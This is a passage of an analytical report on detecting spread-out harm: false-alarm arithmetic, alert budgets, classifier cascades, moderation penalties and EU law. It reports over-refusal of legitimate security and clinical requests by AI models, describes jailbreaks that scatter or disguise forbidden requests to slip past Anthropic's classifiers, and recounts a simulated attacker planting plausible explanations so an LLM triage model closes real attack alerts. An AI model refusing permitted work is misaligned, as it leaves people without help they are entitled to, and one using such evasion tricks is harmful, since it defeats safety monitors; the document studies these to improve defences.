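Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention and checks on who the customer is. Its evidence supports this for a small, potentially very dangerous field, but is a much weaker argument for keeping everyone else's cover letters and medical questions. Customer checks also intrude on privacy, because the provider records who people are instead of what they ask. But a provider can check a customer once, before giving access to the riskiest capabilities, and a hospital can pass the check without handing over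 its patients' conversations.

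## How many false alarms does combining signals cause?

Every extra detector, turn or linked account gives a system another chance to catch spread-out harm, but also to flag someone harmless. The number of false alarms depends on how many tests each person goes through, how much the tests overlap and how rare harm is. A test that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 can flag most heavy users within two months. Even if a rule catches nine in ten attacks, more than 99% of its alarms can be false.

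### Five detectors on one message

Suppose five independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, and the system acts if any of them fires. A harmless message gets through only if it passes all five, so the share of harmless messages flagged is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

With 29 such detectors, one for each risk category in PGuard, the share would be 25%. To bring the joint false alarm rate of five detectors back to 1%, the operator has to set each one to about 0.2%, which makes each one miss more harm.

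The false alarms of real detectors overlap. If five detectors each flagged 1% of harmless messages, the share flagged by at least one would be 1% if they always flagged the same messages and 5% if they never did. Independent detectors would flag about 4.9%, so independence is close to the worst case, at least in theory.

A combined system can still block harmless prompts that each of its safeguards lets through alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless prompts, matched to harmful ones, through the seven safeguards described earlier. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60% of the prompts went unanswered under at least one of them. If the safeguards had erred independently, that figure would have been 81%. The combined system left 83% unanswered, including 23 prompts that every safeguard had let through alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and together they caused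 refusals that neither caused separately.

The thresholds didn't transfer to new traffic. The researchers set one probe's threshold so that it blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions. With that probe in place, 26% of the matched prompts went unanswered, compared with 8% with no safeguard. An operator that adds up the false positive rates in vendors' documents may get a total that is far too low.

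### A thousand turns from one user

Now take a single test with a false positive rate of 0.1% and apply it independently to every turn. The share of harmless users it flags at least once in 1,000 turns is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

The share is 1% after ten turns and 9.5% after 100. Someone who sends 20 messages a day reaches 1,000 in about seven weeks.

False alarms usually cluster on certain users, so the system flags fewer users but flags some of them more often. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of the messages from one user in 100, perhaps because they write crime fiction, and never flags anyone else. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1%. After 1,000 messages per user, the system has flagged only 1% of users, but it has flagged each of them about 100 times.

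Studies have also found that repeated checks raise more false alarms, as the arithmetic predicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two detectors of AI-written text on essays from before ChatGPT's release. The false positive rates rose when the researchers counted applicants instead of essays, because each applicant submits several. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested the common practice of monitoring AI systems by repeating a 5% significance test after every new observation. On two datasets, this raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A test designed for repeated checking did so in 3%.

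### Resets, decay and longer records

Resetting a user's record helps only when the system acts on a total. If one flag is enough to trigger action, a reset doesn't change the 63% chance of a false alarm, because each turn is still tested separately. The table compares four rules over 1,000 turns, with a test that flags 0.1% of a harmless user's turns. A slow attacker sets off the test in 1% of turns throughout. A sudden attacker behaves harmlessly for 900 turns, then sets it off in 4% of the last 100.

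| Rule | Harmless users | Slow attackers | Sudden attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 63% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| Three flags | 8% | 99.7% | 87% |
| Three flags, with the count reset every 100 turns | 0.15% | 56% | 77% |
| Five flags, a threshold adjusted for 1,000 turns | 0.36% | 97% | 54% |

The reset removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses 44% of the slow attackers, because their flags rarely fall close together. Raising the required number of flags as the record grows still catches most of the slow attackers, but it is worse at catching sudden attacks from old accounts, because their long harmless history has already raised the threshold.

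Decay is a gradual reset. If each flag loses half its weight over a fixed number of turns, the half-life, a user's average total settles at

flags per turn × half-life ÷ ln 2

With a half-life of 100 turns, the harmless user averages 0.14 and the slow attacker 1.4. With a half-life of 1,000 turns, the attacker's average rises to 14, but the harmless user's also rises, to 1.4. A longer memory therefore needs a higher threshold.

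A system can multiply likelihood ratios instead of counting flags, and act when the product reaches a limit. If the ratios are correct and the limit is 1/α, the chance of a false alarm never exceeds α, however long the record is. A limit of 100 would flag at most 1% of harmless users. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses a general result of this kind to recognise AI-generated text.

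The guaranteed limit on false alarms delays detection. With the earlier weak signal, whose ratio is 2 when it is present and 0.75 when it is absent, the product for a typical harmful user takes about 44 messages to reach 100. If the same person first sends 900 harmless messages, the product falls so low that it takes roughly 800 more messages to recover. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but each return to zero starts another test, so the guarantee no longer holds.

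*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025), which concerns when a model has generated enough of an answer, describes a compromise. It allows resets but gives each new period a smaller share of the permitted false alarms:

share for period j = 6 ÷ (π²j²)

The first period gets 61% of the total and the tenth gets 0.6%. With an overall limit of 1%, detecting the weak signal takes about 49 messages in the first period and 93 in the tenth, so someone who waits through many resets faces a less sensitive detector.

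Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a simpler method that sets the threshold from whole conversations. They choose the most sensitive threshold at which the share of harmless conversations that ever trigger an alarm, plus a small correction for sample size, stays below the target. For a target of 1%, the correction alone means they need at least 99 harmless conversations to set the threshold.

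This threshold performed about as well as more complex sequential tests and usually raised its alarms earlier. But with Llama Guard's scores as the input, recall stayed below 80% on a set of adversarial conversations. The false alarm target is also an average across all conversations. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of short conversations and 9.1% of long ones, and one conversation in ten is long, it meets a 1% target even though the heaviest users get nearly all the false alarms.

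### When one case in 10,000 is harmful

Corll's rule for conversations had a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. Suppose a service applies it to a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The rule catches 91 of them and flags about 12,000 harmless conversations:

precision = 91 ÷ (91 + 12,000) = 0.75%

For every attack it finds, reviewers read about 132 harmless conversations. The same rule looks excellent when attacks are common:

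| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in Corll's test | 81.5% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.75% |

Corll takes the 81.5% as a sign that the word patterns are specific enough for production use. That follows only if attacks are as common in production as they were in the test. If attacks were one in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, with recall unchanged, for half the flags to be correct.

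Combining signals can reduce false alarms if the system requires them to agree. If a second rule had the same error rates and its mistakes were fully independent of the first rule's, requiring both to fire would raise precision from 0.75% to 36% and lower recall to 82%. Few pairs of detectors are that independent (see the section on combining scores about one item).

### Recall within an alert budget

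If a detector raises more false alarms than the moderation team can review, the team sees only a fraction of what it catches, so an operator can't judge the detector by recall alone. The number of false alarms depends on the volume of content as well as the false positive rate. A rate of 1.2% can be manageable on a small forum but produce far more alarms than a large platform's team can review.

Recall within an alert budget is the share of harmful cases a detector finds within the number of false alarms the operator permits. To measure it, the evaluator sorts all alerts from highest to lowest score, goes down the list until the false alarms reach the limit for the period, and counts the harmful cases found by then. Two detectors with the same overall recall can differ widely on this measure if one ranks its true alerts near the top and the other scatters them through the list.

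AUROC can't replace it. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the kind of running risk score that Splunk made popular in computer security. Their version gives an alert more weight if:

- its rule has a high severity rating
- many alerts affect the same machine or user within a short time
- those alerts are of different kinds
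- alerts of that kind are rare
- the alert doesn't recur on a regular schedule

Across eight sets of security alerts, a weighted combination reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single criterion and 0.72 for severity alone. This is good evidence that combining weak signals improves the ranking. But in a queue with 15,000 false alerts, an AUROC of 0.92 means a true alert has on average 1,200 false ones ranked above it.

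Uetz and colleagues also drop the fixed threshold. Analysts start with the highest-scoring alert and work down the list until their time runs out, so a busy day can't create more work than the team can do. But on a day with many high-scoring false alarms, true alerts lower on the list go unread.

### A simulated network with 26 kinds of attack

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint dated November, is the most detailed test of weak signals within a budget. It simulates a company's computer network, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. In the standard version, 200 people and 23 services produce about 415,000 events a day in 35 logs. The simulator adds 26 kinds of attack, such as a stolen login or an insider copying data, along with harmless activity that resembles them.

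The simplest detectors, called signatures, compare each event with 29 known bad patterns and remember nothing. The fusion method keeps a risk score for every person, device and service, and updates it as follows:

1. A detector reports a signal about an entity with a score s.
2. The system discounts the score by f, the number of times a day that the detector's rule fires, to get a weight w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10).
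3. It adds the weight to the entity's existing risk with the noisy-OR formula from the section on one item.
4. The risk decays, halving every six hours.
5. At a risk of 0.7 the system raises an alert, provided that two signals agree or one has a weight of at least 0.5.

Canale calls this rarity-weighted fusion. A signal with a score of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.55 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.05 if it fires 100 times a day. Three signals with weights of 0.4 in quick succession give a risk of 0.78, which triggers an alert. If they arrive six hours apart, the risk after the third is only 0.56, which is too low to trigger one.

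Another version passes risk between linked entities by also adding 40% of each signal's weight to the entity's neighbours, such as the owner of a suspicious laptop. Entities with more than 150 neighbours don't pass risk on, which prevents the false chains described in the previous section for accounts on a shared café network. In an untuned version, lowering this limit to 50 cut false alarms from 633 to 368 a day, but recall fell from 76% to 70%.

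| Method | False alarms a day | Recall | Recall within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Adding up the scores | 399 | 61% | 2% |
| Noisy-OR with decay | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Rules with exceptions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion with exceptions | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with risk passed between entities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

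Signatures have the highest recall but are useless within the budget. Discounting common signals cut noisy-OR's false alarms almost tenfold at the same recall. The exceptions in the last three rows come from a 12-hour learning period, in which the system starts ignoring rules that fire on a particular person's or machine's ordinary work. Rules with these exceptions did slightly better within the budget than untuned fusion, so in a fair comparison, fusion gains 11 to 19 percentage points, not 49.

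Passing risk between entities helped mainly with attacks that left traces in several parts of the network. Within the budget, it raised recall on these attacks from 62% to 81%, but only from 63% to 66% on attacks confined to one part.

### Three faint anomalies

Canale tested the central claim about weak signals by adding ten bundles to each run. Each bundle contained three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, involving the same person or service. For a person, these might be access at an unusual hour, a new device and a rise in the amount of data read. Signatures caught 25% of the bundles, while rarity-weighted fusion caught 70% but raised about 30 false alarms a day from all activity.

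Detectors that learn each entity's normal behaviour caught even more (87%), as did passing risk between entities without discounts or exceptions (88%), but both methods produced hundreds of false alarms a day. The main benefit of fusion is therefore a list short enough to read. When limited to ten false alarms a day, rarity-weighted fusion found 37% of all the attacks in this experiment, including bundles, while signatures found none.

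A shorter half-life worked better on this network. When Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day and recall within the budget fell from 56% to 33%, because harmless signals accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks instead of a longer half-life, which is consistent with the calculation above for the slow attacker.

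### Limits of the simulation

One pipeline combined most signals but sent the most severe ones straight to analysts. When the company's population and traffic grew tenfold, the pipeline's recall within the review budget fell from 62% to 32%. Computation per event stayed the same, but ten times as much harmless activity could now take the same ten review places ahead of an attack. Recall would fall less at a company that hired more reviewers as it grew.

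The tuned systems also did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. On ten kinds of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, recall fell from 97% to 30% for the version that passes risk between entities, and from 85% to 22% for the rules alone.

The fusion methods had about the same recall when their thresholds were chosen in advance. This is reassuring because recall within a budget is otherwise measured by using the correct answers to pick the best threshold. But the thresholds chosen in advance exceeded the budget of ten in two to four of the seven test networks.

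The pipelines did much worse on real logs. In 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a staged attack, they found the attackers within the budget only once, with an alert that covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. The records come from one kind of log and have no tables connecting users to devices, so there was little for fusion to combine. On records from another real machine, passing risk found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day.

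Attacks are also far too common in the simulation, at about 35 a day for 200 people. At that rate, a method with 63% recall and ten false alarms a day would find about 22 attacks a day, so most of its alerts would be real attacks. If the company had one attack a month, the same method would raise about 480 false alarms for each attack it found.

### Letting a language model clear the queue

Canale then asked language models to read the alerts, with the events behind them, and close those that looked harmless. This is tempting for any service with a long review queue. On a two-day run, it produced these results:

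| Who decides | Recall | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity-weighted fusion alone | 53% | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closes alerts | 30% | 2.7 |
| The same model, with limits on what it may close | 38% | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 closes alerts | 37% | 3.3 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert about 31% to 44% of the attacks that fusion had found. The number of closed alerts alone would not have shown this loss.

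Attackers could make this worse by writing plausible explanations into fields they controlled. A simulated attacker with up to eight tries got flash-lite to close 56% of the cases it had not closed without the attacker's help. Orders addressed to the model rarely worked, so a filter that searches for them would miss the more effective plausible explanations.

Further training had mixed results on a small model. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good verdicts, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack, up from 36%. A second round of training on labelled examples lowered the figure to 13%.

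A better arrangement limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more, and rare severe signals, went straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if it reported high confidence. Over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and never closed all the alerts for an attack, partly because passing risk between entities had given most attacks several alerts. Over three new periods, it closed all the alerts for four attacks, so the first result was partly luck.

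### What carries over to moderation

The percentages don't apply to content moderation. The simulated signals record facts, such as when a device first appeared, whereas a moderation score estimates what a message means, which people disagree about. Whoever runs the simulation also knows which events belong to an attack, but no platform knows this about its own traffic.

The case for discounting common signals is stronger, because it follows from likelihood ratios. A classifier that fires on a third of harmless messages gives little evidence each time it fires, on any service. But the discount can't distinguish a signal that fires often because it is noisy from one that fires often because harm is common. During a wave of spam, it would reduce the weight of the signal that detects the spam. It can also give too much weight to the unusual wording of a small community, because that wording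 is rare. An operator with labelled cases should therefore discount each signal by how often it fires on harmless material.

The trade-off between memory and false alarms should carry over too. The best half-life will not be six hours, though, because a threat to a neighbour may build up in an evening and a grooming case over months. A platform that lets a language model close moderation alerts also needs to have people review a random sample of the closed alerts, to estimate how many were harmful cases.

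### Which users set off false alarms?

False alarms mostly affect people whose ordinary work resembles harm. The best measurements come from security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending computer networks in an official competition. The models refused or gave only vague help for 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious programs, and zero for reading logs.

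Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. They may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for riskier things, but removing the statement from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%, so the models do seem to have treated it as a warning sign. The study measured refusals by three models from 2024, not flags from a moderation system, and had no comparison group of ordinary users.

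There is less evidence about clinicians. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice. Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. Ten refusals are too few to estimate a reliable rate for clinicians, but they suggest that outright refusals are now uncommon.

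Separate classifiers may cause more false alarms. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, two language models used as classifiers wrongly flagged 16% and 45% of 100 harmless prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, a general collection of safe requests that sound dangerous, so these figures overstate the false alarm rate for real patients.

Refusal rates can vary by language as well as by profession. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none of the 400 questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

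Creative writing set off some of Corll's false alarms, but without a count of the harmless fiction in the test, we can't calculate a false alarm rate for novelists and other fiction writers. For heavy users, we have the arithmetic above, and the nearest measurement comes from the admissions essays.

Some apparent false alarms come from debatable labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed its own guard's mistakes and found that many were on prompts labeled safe in the benchmark that a reasonable person might flag. The guard also flagged some plainly ordinary questions, such as ones about family gatherings. Auditors should have people recheck the labels before concluding that a group is treated unfairly or that a detector is better than its score.

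Combining signals can widen the gap in false alarm rates between groups. Suppose each of five independent detectors wrongly flags 1% of most people's messages but 10% of crime writers', and the system flags a message when at least two detectors do. It then flags 0.098% of most people's harmless messages and 8.1% of the writers'. Both rates are lower than with a single detector, but the writers' rate is now 83 times as high as most people's, up from 10 times.

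A service can find such gaps only by measuring the final decision's false positive rate separately for each group, both per message and per user. To distinguish a rate of 2% in one group from 1% in another with reasonable confidence, it needs about 2,300 harmless cases from each group.

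## What should happen when the combined score crosses a threshold?

The right response depends on how likely harm is and on how much damage the response does if the person is innocent. A service can ask a clarifying question on weak evidence, because an innocent user loses only a few seconds. Someone who is permanently banned can lose their customers or years of photographs, so a ban needs much stronger evidence. The combined score should therefore have several thresholds, each tied to a different response.

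### When is it worth acting?

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, W the cost of acting against a harmless case and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > W ÷ (W + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so any unit will do. Suppose a miss counts as 1,000 points of harm. If giving an innocent user a narrower answer counts as 5 points, the threshold is 5 ÷ 1,005, or 0.5%. If a wrongful ban counts as 3,000 points, the threshold is 3,000 ÷ 4,000, or 75%. In the cost formula from the first section, λ is M ÷ W, so the threshold equals 1 ÷ (1 + λ). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, λ is 10 and the threshold is 9%.

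This calculation assumes that the response prevents all the harm, which is rarely true of light measures. If the narrower answer prevents only 30% of the harm, M falls to 300 and the threshold rises to 1.6%. With more than two options, the service should choose the one with the lowest expected cost:

| Response | Harm prevented | Cost to a harmless user | Best choice if the probability of harm is |
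|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | Below 1.6% |
| Narrower answer | 300 | 5 | 1.6% to 28% |
| Seven-day suspension | 800 | 200 | 28% to 93% |
| Permanent ban | 1,000 | 3,000 | Above 93% |

Each threshold comes from comparing a response with the next more severe one. A suspension prevents 500 points more harm than a narrower answer but does 195 points more harm to an innocent user, so its threshold is 195 ÷ (195 + 500), or 28%. The threshold for a ban rises from 75% to 93% because a suspension already prevents most of the harm. A service that can only ban people or leave them alone will therefore ban many people it should have suspended.

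The points are invented, and a real operator would have to choose its own. It may notice lost customers more readily than harm to strangers, which is a reason to write the points down before a scandal forces a decision. The operator also has to calibrate the probability for its own traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a flag from Corll's rule is correct 0.75% of the time, which is too low to justify even the narrower answer in the table.

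Human review takes the same amount of staff time whether or not the case is harmful. If a review took 20 points of staff time and always reached the right verdict, it would be the best choice for any probability of harm between 2.2% and 99.3%. Automatic responses are still useful because reviewers make mistakes and reach their alert limit long before they have read every case above 2.2%. But the example supports having a person check almost every permanent ban.

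### Two detectors in a row

A *cascade* runs a cheap detector on everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a more expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, whose low-cost first layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples. If both detectors must flag a case, their rates multiply:

recall = recall₁ × recall₂

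false positive rate = false positive rate₁ × false positive rate₂

Suppose the first detector sends 98% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones to the second, which flags 90% of the harmful cases it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade catches 88.2% of all harmful cases and flags 0.05% of all harmless ones. If harm is rare and the first detector uses a hundredth as much compute as the second, the cascade uses about 6% as much compute as running the second detector on everything.

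The second detector's rates have to be measured on the cases the first one passes to it. The harmless cases in that group look suspicious, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic is usually too low. If the second detector flagged 20% of these harmless cases instead of 1%, the cascade's false positive rate would be 1%.

The second stage cannot catch a harmful case that the first stage dropped. An operator should set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms there, because each one only leads to a second check.

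OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a cascade in which a fast classifier decides whether content concerns cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether it is dangerous. OpenAI set the first threshold for a recall of at least 90%. The second stage caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of dangerous replies. Multiplying the two stages' recall gives about 70% and 80% for the whole cascade, but these estimates are rough because OpenAI tested the first stage on something like ordinary traffic and the second on deliberately difficult examples. Most of the second stage's flags on those examples were wrong, with a precision of 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for replies.

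### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are detectors trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The version discussed here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for replies, and each could miss content that made sense only when the request and reply were read together. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others got the model to reply in terms that looked innocent without the request.

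Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and then checks the reply against it as the model writes. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The researchers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier.

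That is about half the rate, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak, chance alone would favour the new one by at least this much about one time in four. A better reason to read both parts is that some of the disguised replies can't be understood without the request. Disguising a request can also make the answers worse. One such attack lowered the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

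The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the earlier system, so the researchers turned to cascades. Their final version works like this:

1. A probe on the protected model's internal activity scores every exchange while the model writes its reply.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores as log odds, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is high enough.

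| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of that reduction. In the third row, a newer, more efficient second-stage model cut computing threefold without any cascade, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else. The first stage then accounted for 77% of the remaining computing because it read everything. The probe removed most of that by reusing calculations the protected model has already made. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra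 computing at about 1% of what it takes to run the model, while *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported 23.7% for the first generation.

In December 2025, the researchers ran the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 cases it received. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate may be lower than 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from something other than the cascade. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

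The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the same data they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness, but none of their attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the testing programme got detailed answers to all eight from the version in the third row, with considerable effort and automated tools. All these systems read one conversation at a time, so they don't help with requests that someone spreads over several.

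### From a question to a police referral

The mildest response is to watch an account more closely. The user doesn't notice this, but it exposes more private messages to the service. A clarifying question is more useful if the answer is hard to fake. Suppose the neighbourhood forum puts the probability that the garden message is harmful at 20%, and asks the woman who received it whether she knows the sender. If she would know nine in ten harmless senders but only one in ten harmful ones, the probability rises to 69% if she doesn't know the sender and falls to 2.7% if she does. Asking the sender would tell the forum much less, because a dishonest sender can claim to be a neighbour.

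An AI assistant can give a narrower answer, such as explaining how a type of attack works without providing working code. OpenAI has also used a weaker model as a fallback. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. An innocent programmer could therefore keep working, with some loss of quality. The software notified users when this happened, and they could report mistakes or verify their identity to get the stronger model back.

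Referral to the police doesn't fit neatly at the top of this scale, because a mass killing is far worse than most harm that leads to bans. If a wrongful referral counts as 10,000 points of harm and a missed killing as a million, the formula gives a threshold of 1%. Of the people referred at that threshold, 99 in 100 would be innocent, and armed officers would go to some of their homes. The formula also leaves out the people who would stop discussing violent thoughts with anyone, and the real threats that police would miss among the false ones.

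OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a stricter test. Trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, including patterns of behaviour over time, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

A platform can therefore ban an account without referring its owner to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for breaking its usage policy but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25. The referral threshold may have been too high, but one case isn't enough to settle that. We would also need to know how many people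 OpenAI had banned on similar evidence who never hurt anyone.

### Strikes, suspensions and bans

Meta gives an account a strike for many of the rule violations it finds. The first strike usually brings a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and enough of them lead to a permanent ban. Strikes expire after a year, and severe ones have their own threshold. A strike system is therefore a simple way to combine past decisions by counting them. Since every strike requires a violation, the system doesn't count weaker signals and can't detect harm spread across inputs that each break no rule.

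The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, described these rules in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision about a banned account. The case concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. The account was near but still below the strike threshold when Meta banned it for two posts that threatened a journalist with violence. Meta found those posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

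The Board agreed with the ban but criticised the lack of a penalty between losing access to live video and losing the account. Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking the rules. The Board suggested a period in which a user could read but not post, which would fit violations in ordinary posts better than a ban on live video. The cost table also supports such a penalty, because without one the platform has to choose between a response that is too weak and one that is too strong.

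According to its system card, OpenAI tracks "aggregate risk over time for each account", using strikes and expert review. It allows much advanced security work, but may still warn the user or restrict, suspend or ban the account if it finds signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. OpenAI calls account enforcement "relatively coarse-grained", because honest security researchers are likely to trigger the same monitors.

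When a business customer is penalised, people who did nothing suspicious can lose access too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a whole organisation may lose access to certain models if suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. If the customer labels each end user's requests with an identifier, OpenAI may remove only the suspicious user's access, after human review and warnings. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day period ends has to contact support. In *Cyber Safety*, the company said it planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases. That would spare many honest customers but miss the patterns that account-level tracking is meant to find.

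### What EU law requires

Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must warn the user first, and the suspension must last for a reasonable period. The platform must also assess each case individually, considering the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention.

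Compound risk rarely meets this test. The Act treats content as manifestly illegal when a layperson could tell without any real analysis, whereas compound harm consists of parts that look acceptable. Article 23 therefore doesn't oblige a platform to suspend someone for a pattern of lawful posts. The platform can still do so under its own terms, but then the Act's procedural rules apply:

- Article 17 requires a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke and any use of automation.
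- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't decide complaints by automated means alone.
- Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions don't bind either side.

Article 18 requires a service that hosts users' content to inform the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Small companies are exempt from many of the duties on platforms, including Articles 20, 21 and 23. Those articles apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they don't obviously cover a private conversation with an AI assistant.

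### Punishment for a pattern

Suppose a service suspends someone over ten messages, each of which its rules allow. No single message was the problem, so the service can't point to one if the user asks. The user had no warning that the service would treat the tenth message differently from the first, and can't defend any single message because nobody has objected to one. If a trained model scored the messages, the service may not know why their combined score was so high.

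One reply is that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act alone is allowed. A man who waits outside a woman's house every evening can't excuse himself by pointing out that each visit was legal. A platform can write a rule against such a pattern in advance, such as a ban on piecing together where a private person lives and when she is at home. It can then show the user the messages that together broke the rule, and the user can dispute that interpretation.

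This reply works when the messages themselves reveal the pattern. It is much weaker when the score depends on the account's age, a shared network or a resemblance to past offenders. The service is then penalising someone because people like them often cause harm. It is reasonable to have a person review the account because of such signals, but they are a poor reason to ban it.

Reversible measures do less harm when the decision is wrong. In the cost table, a seven-day suspension does one-fifteenth as much damage as a ban, and it ends even if nobody answers the appeal. But it can still make a freelancer miss a deadline, and repeated short suspensions may amount to a ban without anyone having to justify one.

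If a service records the signals behind a decision, a reviewer can later correct part of the evidence. In the earlier example, ten signals with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 51%. If the user shows that a thief sent the messages behind three of the signals, the reviewer can remove those three. The probability then falls to 11%, below the 28% needed for a suspension, and the service should restore the account. However, keeping the record adds to the privacy risk of storing histories.

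A model that reads all the messages together doesn't produce such a list. The reviewer can rerun it without one message to see how much the score changes. The result is harder to interpret when the harm lies in a combination of messages, because removing either half of a harmful pair may remove all the risk. A written explanation from the model is easier to read, but it may not describe what produced the score.

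Explaining decisions in detail could also help offenders avoid detection. The service can limit this risk by telling the user which conduct and messages led to the decision, and giving the exact weights only to the person who reviews the appeal. The Oversight Board wants users to have access to their history of violations, an explanation of any automation and a chance to appeal in writing. It also says an appeal is ineffective if it reruns the same automated process on the same inputs. A commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* asks Meta to give every penalty and appeal a fixed reference number, so that users can identify the decision they are disputing.

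Even a good appeal process favours people who can document an innocent purpose. A novelist can send the reviewer a manuscript, and a security consultant can send a contract. Someone who asked ten odd questions out of curiosity has nothing like that to send, so limiting how severe a penalty can be without human review protects them better than an appeal does.

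## Which distributed attacks can no combination rule catch?

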